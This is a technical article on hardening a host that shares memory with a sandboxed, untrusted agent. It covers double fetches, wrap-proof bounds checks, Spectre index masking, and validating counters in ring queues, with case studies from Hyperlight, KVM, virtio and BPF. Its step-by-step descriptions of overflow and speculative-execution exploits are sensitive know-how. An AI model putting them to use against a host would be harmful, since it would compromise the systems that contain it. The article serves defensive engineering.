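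The library copies each number into a private variable and uses that variable from then on. But the copy in step 4 starts at the size field, so the library reads those four bytes twice. If the guest sets the size to 100 before step 3 and changes it to 60,000 before step 4, the host ends up with a private buffer of 104 bytes that begins with the number 60,000. This is harmless if the decoder compares that number with the buffer's real size, but a decoder that used it unchecked would read past the end. A host with a similar format can avoid depending on the decoder by overwriting the size in the copy with the checked one.

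A guest that has stopped to wait for an answer can't make this change. Hyperlight's developers still want reads to be safe while the guest is running, because they expect to need this for asynchronous input and output in the future. So they don't decode messages directly in guest memory, even though that would save a copy. The decoder uses ordinary reads, which would probably introduce double fetches.

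The library also restricts which types the host can read from shared memory. It permits integers, for which every pattern of bits is valid, but not Rust's `bool`, whose only valid values are 0 and 1. If the agent wrote 7 and the host read it directly as a `bool`, the program's behavior would be undefined before any check could run. The host should instead read the value as an integer, check that it is 0 or 1, and then convert it to a `bool`.

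*shared_buffer* (2018), a Rust library for Google's Fuchsia operating system, instead handles shared memory only through raw pointers and never creates a Rust reference to it, even temporarily. The compiler assumes that no one else is modifying memory while a reference to it is in use, but the other process can modify shared memory at any time.

References can also leak private data. If the compiler assumes that the host has exclusive use of some memory, it may temporarily store any value there, including a password from elsewhere in the program, as long as it writes the right value in the end. The host's own code would behave the same, but another process could read the password before it is overwritten. This risk applies to pages 0 to 4 of the 14-page layout.

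Fuchsia's library copies data with an ordinary copy function. When it first sets up a buffer, it performs one volatile write of the buffer's address, so LLVM has to assume that other code may be using the memory. This stops LLVM from removing the host's writes as unnecessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the host reads each byte only once. Hyperlight's volatile copy gives better assurance of that for agent-written data.

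A host that uses Fuchsia's library also has to check offsets before passing them to the library. If a requested length is too large, the library shortens the copy and returns the number of bytes it read, but if the offset is beyond the end of the buffer, the library stops the program with an error. An agent that could choose the offset could therefore crash the host.

### How researchers have found double fetches

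Double fetches are hard to find by testing, because the code works correctly unless something changes the data between the two reads. Before February 2013, Jurczyk and Coldwind knew of only one publicly discussed case in the Windows kernel, from 2008. They then built Bochspwn, which runs Windows inside an emulator and logs the kernel's memory accesses. It searches the log for places where the kernel reads the same address in a program's memory more than once within a short time.

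The Bochspwn announcement, *SyScan 2013, Bochspwn paper and slides* (2013), puts the total at around 50 vulnerabilities in the Windows kernel and related drivers. *Bochspwn Reloaded* (Jurczyk, 2017) counts more than 40 that Microsoft had fixed and mentions a few recent additions. Schwarz and colleagues credit the project with 89 double fetches, only 2 of them exploitable. The first two counts are more credible because they come from the people who reported the bugs, and the announcement lists four Microsoft security bulletins.

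Emulation is slow. According to Schwarz and colleagues, starting Windows this way took 15 hours and produced a log of more than 100 gigabytes. Emulation also can't reach drivers for hardware that the emulator doesn't have. Wang, Krinke and colleagues avoided both problems by searching source code for patterns typical of double fetches (*How Double-Fetch Situations turn into Double-Fetch Vulnerabilities*, 2017). They found 90 double fetches in the Linux kernel, 57 of them in drivers, and examined each one by hand. A refined version of the search, which also covered FreeBSD and Android, found six previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable. However, a search of source code can't find reads that only the compiler adds, so it would have missed the Xen bug that Wilhelm found by tracing memory accesses from the hypervisor.

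Schwarz and colleagues combined their cache-timing method with a program that calls the Linux kernel with semi-random arguments. In one hour, they tested 295 system calls on Linux 4.10 and detected apparent double fetches in 68. Their tool then changed the values between the two reads, but this caused no failures. On Linux 4.6, it found one exploitable bug, which was already known. On their test machine, the method needs at least 596 processor cycles between the two reads, so it too would miss a window of two instructions.

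Most double fetches in these studies were therefore harmless, often because the kernel checked the value again after the second read. An agent's host has much less code that touches shared memory than a kernel does, so its developers can reasonably ban all double fetches instead of working out which are dangerous.

Later research has focused more on making double fetches harmless. *SafeFetch* (Duta, Aloserij and Giuffrida, 2024) changes Linux to keep a private copy of everything a system call reads from a program. If the call reads the same address again, it gets the saved value. An earlier system, Midas, used page permissions instead. When a program tried to change a page that a system call had read, Midas gave the program a new copy of the page and kept the old one for the call.

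Copying was much faster. On LMBench, a set of tests of basic operating-system functions, SafeFetch added an average of 4.4% to the running time, while Midas added about 36%. The worst result in any single test was 22% for SafeFetch and 279% for Midas. Duta and colleagues were comparing their own system with a competitor, but the size of the gap makes sense because copying a few bytes takes far less time than changing the permissions of a page. In their sample of about 317 million system calls, 64% read nothing from the program's memory and another 29% read only one block.

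### Alternatives to copying

Copying takes more time and memory as messages get larger, so a host that receives large results may do better to freeze them and read them in place. The host must then ensure that nothing can write to the pages, but it can use ordinary parsing code, because unchanging memory can't cause a data race.

When memory is shared between virtual machines, the host can withdraw the agent's write access to its pages by changing the second-stage page table. Changing the table entry is quick, but each processor core caches recently used entries and may keep using an old one that permits writing. The hypervisor has to clear the cached entries on every core that is running the agent and wait for them all to finish. Under KVM, the host also has to replace the memory slot.

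If the host and agent are two ordinary processes, the host also can't use `mprotect` to withdraw the agent's access, because `mprotect` changes only the caller's own mappings.

Withdrawing access costs about the same for a small message as for a large one. It becomes faster than copying above this size:

break-even size = copying speed × time needed to withdraw and restore access

At the assumed copying speed of 10 gigabytes per second, this gives:

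| Time to withdraw and restore access | Break-even size |
|---|---|
| 5 microseconds | 50,000 bytes |
| 20 microseconds | 200,000 bytes |
| 100 microseconds | 1,000,000 bytes |

The time depends on the hypervisor, the number of cores and how busy they are, so developers should measure it on their own system.

Between Linux processes, the host can accept only memory files that have a write seal. The system calls for this take about 2.6 microseconds, as long as copying 26,000 bytes. The kernel must also clear each new file's pages and map them in both processes.

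If clearing and mapping a page takes 0.2 microseconds, sealing saves about 0.2 of the 0.4 microseconds that copying the page would take. Sealing is then faster only if the agent sends at least 13 pages, or 53,248 bytes. For a screen image of 2,025 pages, it would save roughly 0.4 milliseconds. If clearing and mapping a page takes longer than copying it, sealing is slower at every size.

**Marking data as untrusted.** RLBox, a C++ library that Firefox uses to isolate third-party code, makes it harder for programmers to forget a check. It gives every value from the sandbox the type `tainted`. The compiler rejects code that uses a tainted value where the host needs an ordinary one, such as the length of a copy. To get an ordinary value, the programmer calls a function that makes a private copy of the tainted one and passes that copy to a checking routine.

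A host that uses RLBox still has to copy data before checking it, and RLBox doesn't verify that the checking routine is correct. Its types add almost nothing to the running time because the compiler enforces them, but developers have to rewrite the code that handles the sandbox's data. A host in another language can do the same by giving unchecked messages their own type, which only the checking function can convert. This is worthwhile for messages of any size, particularly if several developers work on the host.

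With these estimates, the choice by size is fairly simple:

| Size of the message | Between processes | Between virtual machines |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4,088 bytes, one slot | copy | copy |
| Up to about 50,000 bytes | copy | copy |
| About 50,000 bytes to 1 megabyte | copy, unless measurements favor sealing | copy, unless measurements favor withdrawing access |
| Above 1 megabyte | consider sealed memory | consider withdrawing access |

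The host may not need to copy the final result of a run if it can stop the agent before reading it. Once no process, virtual processor or device can write to the pages, the host can read a result of any size in place, but it has to be certain that they have all stopped. An agent in a container may have started another process that still has a writable mapping, so the host should end every process in the container, not just the one that reported the result.

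## Checking offsets, lengths and values

The agent can't change the host's private copy of a message, but anything in that copy may still be false. So the host has to check each offset and length before using it to compute an address, and each value before acting on it. The checks below assume the host has read each field only once, so the number it checks is also the number it uses.

### Bounds checks that cannot wrap

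The obvious way to check that data lies inside a region is to add its offset and size and compare the sum with the region's length. But a 64-bit integer can't hold 2⁶⁴ or more. In many languages a sum that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from 0, so a huge offset plus a small size can give a very small result. For a region of 4,096 bytes:

| Offset | Size | Sum as a 64-bit number | Result of the simple test | Correct result |
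|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96 | 4,096 | accept | accept |
| 4,000 | 97 | 4,097 | reject | reject |
| 2⁶⁴ − 2 | 4 | 2 | accept | reject |
| 100 | 2⁶⁴ − 50 | 50 | accept | reject |

One correct form uses a checked addition, which reports whether the sum wrapped. With gcc or Clang, the host can write:

```c
if (__builtin_add_overflow(offset, size, &end) || end > length)
    return ERROR;
```

The other form needs no addition:

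```c
if (size > length || offset > length - size)
    return ERROR;
```

The two forms accept the same inputs if all the numbers are unsigned. In the second form, the host has to compare the size with the length first. If the size were 5,000 and the host skipped that comparison, 4,096 − 5,000 would wrap to 2⁶⁴ − 904, and almost any offset would pass. If the agent's fields are 32 bits wide, the host can also convert them to 64 bits before adding, since the sum of two 32-bit numbers always fits in 64 bits.

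Signed numbers cause a related problem. A length of −1 passes a test for "at most 4,088", and `memcpy` then treats it as 2⁶⁴ − 1. OSV's *CVE-2026-64283* (2026) describes a bug of this kind in Linux's KVM. A host process can store a guest's memory in a special file and give KVM an offset into that file. KVM added the offset and size as signed numbers, so an offset close to 2⁶³ made the sum negative. The negative sum was less than the file's length, so KVM accepted the offset. The bug affected Linux from version 6.8 until the fix in 7.1.4.

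A developer on the kernel mailing list had proposed a checked addition for the same function, in a reply to *[PATCH v6 16/43] KVM*. The fix instead treats the numbers as unsigned, which is enough because KVM separately limits the size to less than 2⁴³ and rejects negative offsets, so the unsigned sum can't reach 2⁶⁴. A checked addition is easier to review because it doesn't depend on limits elsewhere in the code. Ene, in *[PATCH] KVM*, used one in another part of KVM, which had added an untrusted offset to a structure's size without checking for overflow.

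The data also has to fit where the host copies it. Checkmarx's *CVE-2025-58150* describes a bug in Xen's tracing code, which wrote data from a guest into fixed-size variables without limiting the amount, so the guest could choose a size larger than the variable.

Developers can also write a correct check and then forget to use it everywhere. According to *CXL Type3 Set Feature*, a bug report on QEMU, one function handled eight kinds of request but checked the offset and length for only two of them. In the other six, a guest could choose an offset of up to 65,535 and a length of up to 2,016 bytes, for a buffer of 2 or 3 bytes. One of these buffers was six bytes from a pointer that QEMU itself used. This mistake is less likely if a single function on the host does both the checking and the copying, and no other host code touches the shared region.

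### The overflow in Hyperlight 0.1.0

Hyperlight 0.1.0 used the simple test. It compared `offset + size` with the size of the sandbox's memory, and the guest could influence some of the offsets. The following analysis is based on a reading of the source code, not on a reported attack.

Rust's default development build stops with an error when an addition overflows, but its default release build lets the sum wrap. Suppose a release build maps the sandbox's memory at address 0x7f0000001000. When the host collects a message, it reads the message's position from a field the guest can write, then adds the start of the buffer:

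1. The guest picks a position that makes the resulting offset 2⁶⁴ − 2.
2. The host prepares to read the message's 4-byte length there. The sum of offset and size wraps to 2, which is less than the memory size, so the check passes.
3. The host adds the offset to the base address. This addition wraps too and gives 0x7f0000000ffe, two bytes before the start of the memory.
4. The host tries to read the first byte.

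On Linux, step 4 fails because Hyperlight places a *guard page* on each side of the memory. A guard page has no permissions, so any access to it causes a fault. By default, Linux then ends the host process. The guest has crashed the host but hasn't read or changed the host's private data.

On Windows, version 0.1.0 allocated the extra pages but left them readable and writable, with a note in the code to protect them later. The same read would have succeeded there and returned two bytes from the extra page and two from the sandbox's memory. The guest would gain little from this because the extra page held nothing private.

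By version 0.15.0, Hyperlight had switched to a checked addition and protected the guard pages on Windows. Its tests now include accesses at offsets near the top of the 64-bit range, such as an 8-byte read that starts at 2⁶⁴ − 4.

### What guard pages can catch

Guard pages are most useful when code accesses memory in order, because it has to touch the guard page before it reaches anything beyond. In Hyperlight 0.1.0, for example, the host decodes a message and then clears the space from the message's position to the end of the data, calculating the number of bytes by subtraction. If a guest placed a valid message at position 200 but gave 100 as the end of the data, the byte count would wrap to 2⁶⁴ − 100. The bounds check would still pass, because adding the position back wraps to a small number.

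The host would then write zeros from position 200 onward. On Linux, the guard page after the sandbox's memory would stop it. On Windows, the host could have continued through the unprotected spare page and into any writable memory that followed.

An access far past the end of a region can miss the guard page. For example, an offset 1 million bytes past the end skips over a 4,096-byte guard page. Guard pages also can't protect neighboring fields in one structure, such as the pointer in the QEMU report. Other code may also remove the protection. Hyperlight 0.1.0 could run a guest inside the host process instead of in a virtual machine. According to its source code, in that mode it made the whole allocation, including the guard pages, readable, writable and executable.

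Linux developers also avoid relying on guard pages. Christopherson (2024), in *KVM*, added a check that an access to guest memory stays within its page, partly because the host process may not have put a guard page after the guest's memory. A host should use guard pages to catch its own mistakes, but still check every offset. Accessing a guard page normally ends the process, so an agent that can make the host access one can stop the host.

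### How Hyperlight collects a message

To find a message, Hyperlight's host library follows the pointer at the start of the buffer to the end of the data, then a back-pointer in the last 8 bytes to the newest message, whose 4-byte length doesn't count those four bytes. The guest can write all three numbers, and the two versions of the library treat them differently:

| Number or step | Version 0.1.0 | Version 0.15.0 |
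|---|---|---|
| End of the data | at least 16, at most the buffer's size | same |
| Position of the message | no limit | at least 8, and at least 16 bytes before the end |
| Adding 4 to the message's length | plain addition | checked addition |
| Resulting size | no limit before the host allocates memory | must fit between the position and the back-pointer |
| Clearing the message afterwards | the subtraction can wrap | the limit on the position prevents wrapping |

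Suppose the end is 1,000 and the position is 600. The message then has 1,000 − 600 − 8 = 392 bytes of space, so its length field can be at most 388. Version 0.15.0 rejects any larger length before allocating a private buffer.

Version 0.1.0 allocated the buffer before the copy's bounds check ran, so the guest could put a number close to 2³² in the length field and make the host request about 4 gigabytes. The check would normally reject that size, but by then the request might already have failed, and Rust normally ends the process when it can't get memory. A host should therefore check a length before allocating anything, and also limit the total memory that one agent's unfinished messages can use.

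The agent can also waste the host's time with a length that causes no invalid access. Firecracker, a program that runs micro-VMs, had this problem with a device that reports a guest's memory statistics. An oversized length in a descriptor could temporarily stall the loop that handles the virtual machine's events, so the developers limited the length. The 14-page layout limits both problems because no message can exceed 4,088 bytes.

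### Offsets instead of pointers

A pointer that the agent puts in a message is useless to the host, because the two sides usually map the shared region at different addresses. Using it directly would also be dangerous, because the agent could choose any address in the host's own memory. Messages should instead contain offsets from the start of the region or slot, and the host should add them to a base address from its private memory.

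The Rust code in Snix's *guest_memory.rs*, from a library for writing hypervisors, has separate types for a guest's physical address and for an offset inside a memory region, so confusing them causes a compiler error. To convert an address to an offset, the library subtracts the region's starting address, then checks that the subtraction did not wrap and that the result is less than the region's length. These checks cover only the first byte, so code that reads more than one byte also has to check the size of the read.

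The host should check an offset against the smallest area that could contain the data. In the 14-page layout, an offset of 20,000 is inside the region, but it points to the host's own counter page, so it can't be the position of a result. If each offset counts from the start of its slot, the limit is 4,096 and the agent can't refer to any other page.

The host sometimes needs the agent to refer to something in the host's private memory, such as an open file or an unfinished tool call. The host can keep these in a private table and give the agent an entry number. When the agent sends a number back, the host checks that the entry exists and belongs to that agent. This also avoids revealing the host's memory addresses, which would help the agent exploit another bug.

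### Lengths inside messages

A message often contains further lengths, and an agent can falsify any of them. Suppose the agent sends a 64-byte tool request that starts with two 4-byte lengths, 11 for the tool's name and 60 for the arguments. The total is below 4,088 and both inner lengths are below 64, but together the parts need 8 + 11 + 60 = 79 bytes. A host that copied the message into a reused 4,096-byte buffer would read 15 bytes left over from an earlier message. If that message came from another agent, this could reveal that agent's data.

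The host can prevent this by tracking how many bytes remain. It starts with 64, subtracts 8 for the two lengths and 11 for the name, and has 45 left. The arguments' stated length is 60, so the host rejects the message. Each inner length has to fit in the bytes remaining in the part that contains it.

Saleh (2026), in *[PATCH v8 3/6] KVM*, fixed a mistake of this type in protected KVM, a version for Arm processors that doesn't trust the Linux host. A firmware component returns a record that begins at a given offset and ends with a list of memory ranges. The old code checked only that the offset was no larger than the total length. With a length of 100 and an offset of 96, the check would pass even though only four bytes remained. The new code checks that the fixed part of the record fits before reading the number of ranges, then checks that the whole list fits too.

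Saleh also removed warnings from these checks because a failed check would have crashed the kernel. The firmware is supposed to be trustworthy, so the patch mainly protects against firmware bugs. An agent's host can expect deliberately false records, and should reject them and keep running.

Counts need the same care as lengths because multiplication can wrap too. If each record takes 16 bytes and the agent gives a count of 2⁶⁰ + 1, the total wraps to 16 bytes in 64-bit arithmetic. Instead of multiplying, the host can check that the count is at most the number of remaining bytes divided by 16. A 4,088-byte message has room for 255 such records.

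Formats such as JSON allow lists inside lists, so the agent also controls how deeply a message is nested. A message of 4,088 opening brackets makes some parsers call themselves 4,088 times, which may exhaust the thread's stack. A limit of perhaps 20 levels should be enough for tool requests. Compressed data also needs a limit on its expanded size, since a small message can expand to many megabytes.

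### Values with invalid or misleading bit patterns

Hyperlight uses a Rust trait called `AllValid` to enforce its ban on reading types with invalid bit patterns, such as `bool`. A trait is a property that the compiler can require of a type, and the library's read function accepts only types marked `AllValid`. To add another type, a programmer must mark the addition as `unsafe`, which in Rust means that the compiler can't verify the claim, here that every bit pattern is valid for the type.

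Messages often include a value from a fixed list of named options, such as the kind of message. If the host knows five kinds, numbered 0 to 4, it should read the number as an integer, reject anything above 4, and only then convert it to the named type. Rust strings must be valid UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, so the host should read text as bytes and convert it with a function that reports errors. C strings normally end with a zero byte. The agent can leave this byte out, and a function that searches for it will then run past the end of the message.

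Every bit pattern is a valid floating-point value, but some represent NaN ("not a number"), and almost every comparison with NaN is false. If the host rejects an order total that is below 0 or above 10,000, NaN passes because both comparisons are false. The host should instead accept a total only if it is at least 0 and at most 10,000, which NaN fails. Storing money as whole cents in an integer avoids the problem.

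A range check can't show that a total is correct. In this example, though, the host supplied the orders, prices and tax rates, so it could recompute the total if an error would be expensive.

### WebAssembly memory

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that a runtime translates into machine code. A host can run an agent's code as a WebAssembly *module* inside its own process. The module can access only the memories the runtime gives it, and each memory is a single block of bytes that starts at address 0.

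In an ordinary memory, an instruction's address is the sum of a 32-bit number computed by the program and a 32-bit constant in the instruction. The sum is at most 2³³ − 2, so a runtime can keep an access inside a reserved range without checking it:

1. The runtime reserves 8 gigabytes of addresses plus one page, which uses almost no physical memory.
2. It gives read and write permission only to the part that the module currently has, such as the first 65,536 bytes.
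3. The module's instructions run without a bounds check. An access past the permitted part hits an address with no permissions.
4. The processor raises a fault, and the runtime stops the module with an error.

This acts as a very large guard page, and no offset in an instruction can reach past it. Some runtimes reserve less and add explicit checks to instructions with large constant offsets. According to Dev Newsletter's *State of WebAssembly 2026* (2026), WebAssembly 3.0 also added memories with 64-bit addresses. A runtime can't reserve the full 64-bit address range, so it has to check bounds in code.

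The reserved range restricts the module's own instructions, but host functions are ordinary machine code that can reach the whole process. When a module passes an offset and a length to a host function, the host has to check both. Suppose the memory has 65,536 bytes, and the module passes an offset of 4,294,967,000 and a length of 1,000. If the host adds them as 32-bit numbers, the sum wraps around to 704, so a check that only compares the sum with the memory size would pass. The host would then read far outside the module's memory. The read might hit the reserved range and cause a fault, and the host could crash because a runtime may not be able to recover safely from a fault in host code.

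After calling back into the module, the host should also look up the memory's size and base address again, because the module may have enlarged its memory and the runtime may have moved it. If several threads share the memory, the host must copy data before checking it, as with any other shared region. Otherwise, the module can't run while the host function is running, so the contents stay fixed until the host function returns or calls the module.

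Ordinary WebAssembly memory has no read-only pages, so a module can overwrite anything in a memory it uses, including a task that the host put there. A proposal called memory control would give programs more control over their memory, but it is at an early stage. The WebAssembly Community Group had a vote on its June 2024 agenda to move the proposal to phase 2, but the WebAssembly proposals list has it in phase 1. Wasmtime's *Wasm Proposals* lists memory control among the proposals that this widely used runtime doesn't implement.

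The host therefore has to keep its own copy of the task, or let the module request parts of it through a host function. In newer versions of WebAssembly, a module can use several memories and each instruction names the one it accesses, so a host could instead put the task in a second memory and refuse to load any module containing an instruction that writes to it. Searching for these instructions would be easier than searching machine code for WRPKRU, since WebAssembly instructions can't be hidden inside other instructions. The search isn't a standard feature, so the host's developers would have to write it themselves and make sure no other module could write to that memory.

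Separate memories also limit the damage from the module's own mistakes. Within one memory, an out-of-bounds read can still return neighboring data, according to *WebAssembly Segmented Memory (and friends)* (tamnd, 2026), a set of personal notes.

### Index masking

While a bounds check is waiting for data, the processor often predicts the outcome and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results but doesn't undo changes to the cache. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit this.

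Suppose the host has a private table of five tools, and the agent's request contains a tool number:

1. The agent sends many valid numbers, so the processor learns to predict that the check will pass.
2. The agent sends a number far outside the table, chosen so that the entry would lie at a secret byte in the host's memory.
3. Before the comparison finishes, the processor reads the secret byte and uses it to calculate the address of another read.
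4. The comparison finishes, and the host correctly rejects the request.
5. The agent times memory accesses to find out which address the processor loaded in step 3, and works out the secret from that.

Step 3 works only if the host code uses the result of one read to choose the address of a second, so most bounds checks aren't exploitable. But shared memory can make step 5 easier, because if the second read falls in the shared region, the host and agent use the same cached data, and the agent can measure directly which part the host loaded.

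*Index masking* keeps the number inside the table even when the processor has predicted wrongly. For a table of eight entries, the host can combine the index with 7 using a bitwise AND, which always gives a number from 0 to 7. For other sizes, Linux calculates a mask without a branch that the processor could predict:

mask = NOT (index OR (size − 1 − index)), shifted right by 63 bits

The shift copies the top bit into every position. For index 3 in a table of five, the top bit of 3 OR 1 is 0, so the mask is all ones and the index stays 3. For index 9, the subtraction gives −5, whose top bit is 1, so the mask is 0 and the index becomes 0.

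The host still needs the ordinary check, because masking alone would turn a request for tool 9 into a request for a different, valid tool. But once the check has ruled out numbers above 7, AND 7 changes nothing, so the compiler may remove the instruction. Linux hides the calculation from the compiler for this reason. Host developers should use a function that does the same and inspect the compiled code.

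Masking works less well for the length of a copy. The host can instead copy a whole fixed-size slot, or insert an instruction that makes the processor wait for the comparison to finish. Waiting slows the host down, but only slightly if it happens once per message.

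## Running a queue that the agent can write to

Copying and checking make a single message safe to use. The agent usually sends many messages, so it and the host also need to know which slots hold new messages and which are free. In the 14-page layout, they track this with two counters, and the agent can write any number to its own counter.

### A ring with eight slots

A ring with one *producer*, which adds messages, and one *consumer*, which removes them, doesn't need a lock, because each side changes only its own counter. The agent is the producer of results and the host is the consumer. Both counters start at 0 and only go up. The write counter is the number of messages the agent has written so far, and the read counter is the number the host has finished reading. Two formulas give everything else:

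messages waiting = write counter − read counter

slot of the next message = read counter mod 8

The agent may add a message if fewer than eight are waiting. After filling slot 7, it returns to slot 0.

Suppose the host has read 100 messages. Since 100 = 12 × 8 + 4, the next one is in slot 4, which is page 9 of the region and starts at byte 36,864. If the write counter is 103, three messages are waiting, in slots 4, 5 and 6.

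The host keeps its read counter in private memory and publishes a copy on page 4, where the agent looks to see which slots are free. To collect a message, the host does the following:

```c
uint64_t w = __atomic_load_n(&agent_page->written, __ATOMIC_ACQUIRE);
uint64_t waiting = w - host.read;
if (waiting > 8)  return END_RUN;
if (waiting == 0) return EMPTY;
copy_slot(buffer, host.read % 8);
host.read++;
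__atomic_store_n(&host_page->read, host.read, __ATOMIC_RELEASE);
```

The code reads the agent's counter once. `host.read` is the private counter. The acquire load on the first line stops the processor from reading the slot before it has read the agent's counter. The release store on the last line stops it from publishing the new counter, which marks the slot as free, before the copying has finished. Otherwise, an honest agent could write its next message into the slot while the host was still copying the last one.

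### Counter values the host must refuse

With a private read counter of 100, the host responds to the agent's counter as follows:

| Write counter | Difference | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | waits, because the ring is empty |
| 103 | 3 | reads the message in slot 4 |
| 108 | 8 | reads the message in slot 4; the ring is full |
| 109 | 9 | refuses |
| 99 | 2⁶⁴ − 1 | refuses |

A single comparison catches both kinds of impossible value, because subtracting 100 from 99 wraps to a huge unsigned number.

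A write counter of 109 would mean that eight slots held nine messages. Positions 100 and 108 both fall in slot 4, so a host that accepted the number would read that slot twice. If the host had set aside a private list with room for eight messages, the ninth would overflow it. A larger false value could also keep the host busy. If the agent raised its counter by 2⁴⁰ and the host took half a microsecond per message, a loop that ran until the counters matched would last about six days.

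False values within the permitted range do much less damage. If the agent raises its counter from 103 to 108 without writing anything, the host reads five slots of old data, which the agent could have sent again anyway. If the agent lowers the counter from 105 to 102, it only withdraws three of its own messages.

The number of slots should be a power of two, so that the slots stay in order if a counter wraps to zero. At a million messages per second, a 64-bit counter would take about 585,000 years to wrap, but a 32-bit counter would take 72 minutes. With 10 slots, a 32-bit counter's last value, 4,294,967,295, falls in slot 5 and the next value, 0, falls in slot 0, so the ring skips slots 6 to 9. With eight slots, the ring moves from slot 7 to slot 0 as usual.

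### Keeping the queue's state private

The host should keep anything it needs to remember in private memory and never read it back from shared memory. This includes its own counter on page 4, even though the agent's mapping of that page is read-only. Suppose a forgotten writable mapping let the agent change the counter from 100 to 99. If the host relied on page 4, it would process message 99 again, and if that message contained a tool call to place an order, the tool might place the order twice. With a private counter, the host would continue at message 100, and the false value would confuse only the agent. The number of slots, the region's address and the list of unfinished tool calls also belong in private memory.

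Linux's virtio drivers broke this rule until 2021. The roles are reversed there, with the guest defending itself against the device, which the host usually provides. Tsirkin and Hajnoczi, in *The VIRTIO Lessons*, explain that drivers used to trust devices because a hypervisor could read and change all of a guest's memory anyway. That trust became unsafe when virtio began to be used for confidential virtual machines and for VDUSE, which lets an ordinary program act as a virtio device for the Linux kernel.

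In both cases, the driver can give the device access to a limited area of memory and copy data between that area and private buffers. But the driver also recorded each buffer's address and length in a descriptor that the device could change. When the device had finished with a buffer, the driver read the address and length back to decide what to copy and release. If the device changed the length of a 2,048-byte buffer to 60,000, the driver might copy far too much.

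*Untrusted device support for virtio* (Wang, 2021) proposed keeping the addresses and lengths in a private structure. The driver still writes descriptors for the device but no longer reads them back. The first version, from April, applied this only to devices that used the kernel's interface for direct memory access, to limit the effect on speed. By June, *Do not read from descriptor ring* had extended it to every queue in the older split format. Drivers for the newer packed format already did almost the same. Simple network tests showed almost no slowdown, although processor use rose slightly on a 40-gigabit connection.

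Private records also let a driver check what the device reports. When a device returns a buffer, it reports how many bytes it wrote. A follow-up by Wang (2021) that October added a check of this number against a private list of buffer lengths. Linux developers soon reverted the check because some existing devices reported wrong lengths. The designer of a new agent sandbox can enforce such a check from the start, before anything comes to depend on not having it.

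Another 2021 patch, by Kleen, dealt with the list of free descriptors, in which each entry gives the number of the next. The device could change these numbers. Kleen added checks to stop the list from leading outside the ring, but accepted that it could still form a loop, since that would only stall the guest. A host that keeps its list of free buffers in private memory avoids both problems.

Some of the hardening took longer. Shishkin (2023) proposed protecting the descriptor index against Spectre attacks, but according to Tsirkin and Hajnoczi, the virtio drivers in Linux 6.6, released later that year, still used none of the kernel's functions for such protection.

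### Permissions in the BPF ring buffer

Linux's BPF system checks that small programs are safe, then runs them inside the kernel when certain events occur. The kernel, as the producer, writes the programs' records to the BPF ring buffer, and an ordinary process, the consumer, reads them. The process can read the data and the producer's counter but can write only the consumer's counter. According to a comment in the kernel's source code, the two counters are on separate pages so that the process can't change the producer's position.

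Linux later added a ring for the opposite direction, in which the process is the producer:

| Part of the ring | Process's access when the kernel produces | Process's access when the process produces |
|---|---|---|
| Data | read | read and write |
| Producer's counter | read | read and write |
| Consumer's counter | read and write | read |

The first arrangement suits a stream of updates from a host to an agent. The second is the same as the result slots in the 14-page layout. According to the comment, the kernel must validate every record with that arrangement.

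Even when the process can write only a single counter, it can cause trouble. Until a fix in 2024, a process could make the kernel reuse memory too early in a ring of 16,384 bytes:

1. The process sets the consumer's counter to 12,288, although the kernel has not written anything yet.
2. A BPF program reserves record A, which fills positions 0 to 12,295, including an 8-byte header.
3. The program reserves record B, which fills positions 12,296 to 24,591. The kernel subtracts 12,288 from the new end, 24,592, and gets 12,304, so it concludes that the record fits.
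4. The ring starts again at position 16,384, so part of record B overlaps the header of record A.

The BPF program could then overwrite a header that the kernel needed later, which could crash the kernel. With the fix, the kernel stores the starting position of the oldest unfinished record in memory the process can't write to, and refuses any reservation that would extend more than one full ring past that position. Rejecting a consumer counter that is ahead of the producer's wouldn't have been enough, because the process could wait until after step 2 to change it.

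According to *BPF ring buffer* in the Linux kernel documentation, a producer gets an immediate error when the ring is full, instead of waiting for space. To avoid unnecessary notifications, the kernel wakes the consumer for a new record only if the consumer has already caught up, because a consumer still working through earlier records will find the new one anyway. A host that sends updates to an agent can use both techniques so that a slow agent doesn't hold it up.

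### Split and packed virtio queues

Virtio buffers can have any size and address, and a device can finish requests out of order. Virtio's *split queue* has three parts. The driver describes a buffer in the *descriptor table* and puts the descriptor's number in the *available ring*. When the device has finished, it puts that number in the *used ring*, along with how many bytes it wrote. Both rings have counters like those of the eight-slot ring, so a host that serves an agent's driver can make the same check on the available ring. It must also check that the descriptor number is within the table.

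A descriptor can point to another that continues the same request, and the agent can link such a chain back to its start. The host should therefore stop following a chain after reading as many descriptors as the table holds.

A *packed queue*, as Red Hat explains, combines the three parts into one ring. The driver writes a descriptor and the device later overwrites it to report that it has finished. Two bits, AVAIL and USED, show whose turn it is. Their meaning changes on every lap around the ring, so that neither side mistakes an old entry for a new one:

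| Lap | Bits when the driver offers a buffer | Bits when the device returns it |
|---|---|---|
| First, third, fifth | AVAIL 1, USED 0 | AVAIL 1, USED 1 |
| Second, fourth, sixth | AVAIL 0, USED 1 | AVAIL 0, USED 0 |

The host keeps its position and the current lap's bit in private memory. The queue has no write counter, so the agent can't claim that 2⁴⁰ messages are waiting. But the agent can keep offering new descriptors as fast as the host returns them, so the host still needs to limit how many it handles at a time.

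The agent can also change a descriptor's address or length while the host is working on the request, so the host has to copy the whole descriptor before checking it and keep the copy until the request is finished. Mistakes in handling guest requests still happen in mature software. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-48914*, QEMU's virtual disk device did not properly check the size of a guest's buffers before writing data, so a privileged guest could make QEMU write outside a buffer in the host's memory.

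### Hyperlight's queue proposal

Hyperlight currently passes messages through two stacks in shared memory, and each call from the guest stops the virtual machine. Hyperlight's *HIP 0001* proposes replacing the stacks with packed queues. The guest could then submit several calls and stop the virtual machine only once, and the host could answer the calls in any order. The proposal was still open in June 2026, and so was andreiltd's *feat(virtq): add high-level packed virtqueue producer/consumer api*, a pull request with code for it.

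The proposal tells the host to treat everything the guest provides as untrusted, and lists these checks:

- Each buffer's address must lie in the part of the guest's memory set aside for sharing.
- Each length must stay within the buffer.
- The host must use volatile reads for a buffer's contents, in case the guest changes them at the same time.
- The host must keep track of which side currently owns each buffer, and never read one that it doesn't own.
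- After each operation, the host must check that the queue's state is still consistent, and make the sandbox unusable if it isn't.

The ring of eight fixed slots needs fewer checks than a packed queue, because the agent never supplies an address and the counters show which side owns each slot. The ring is therefore the better choice for small tool requests. A packed queue is worth the extra checks if the agent streams data or has many requests open at once.

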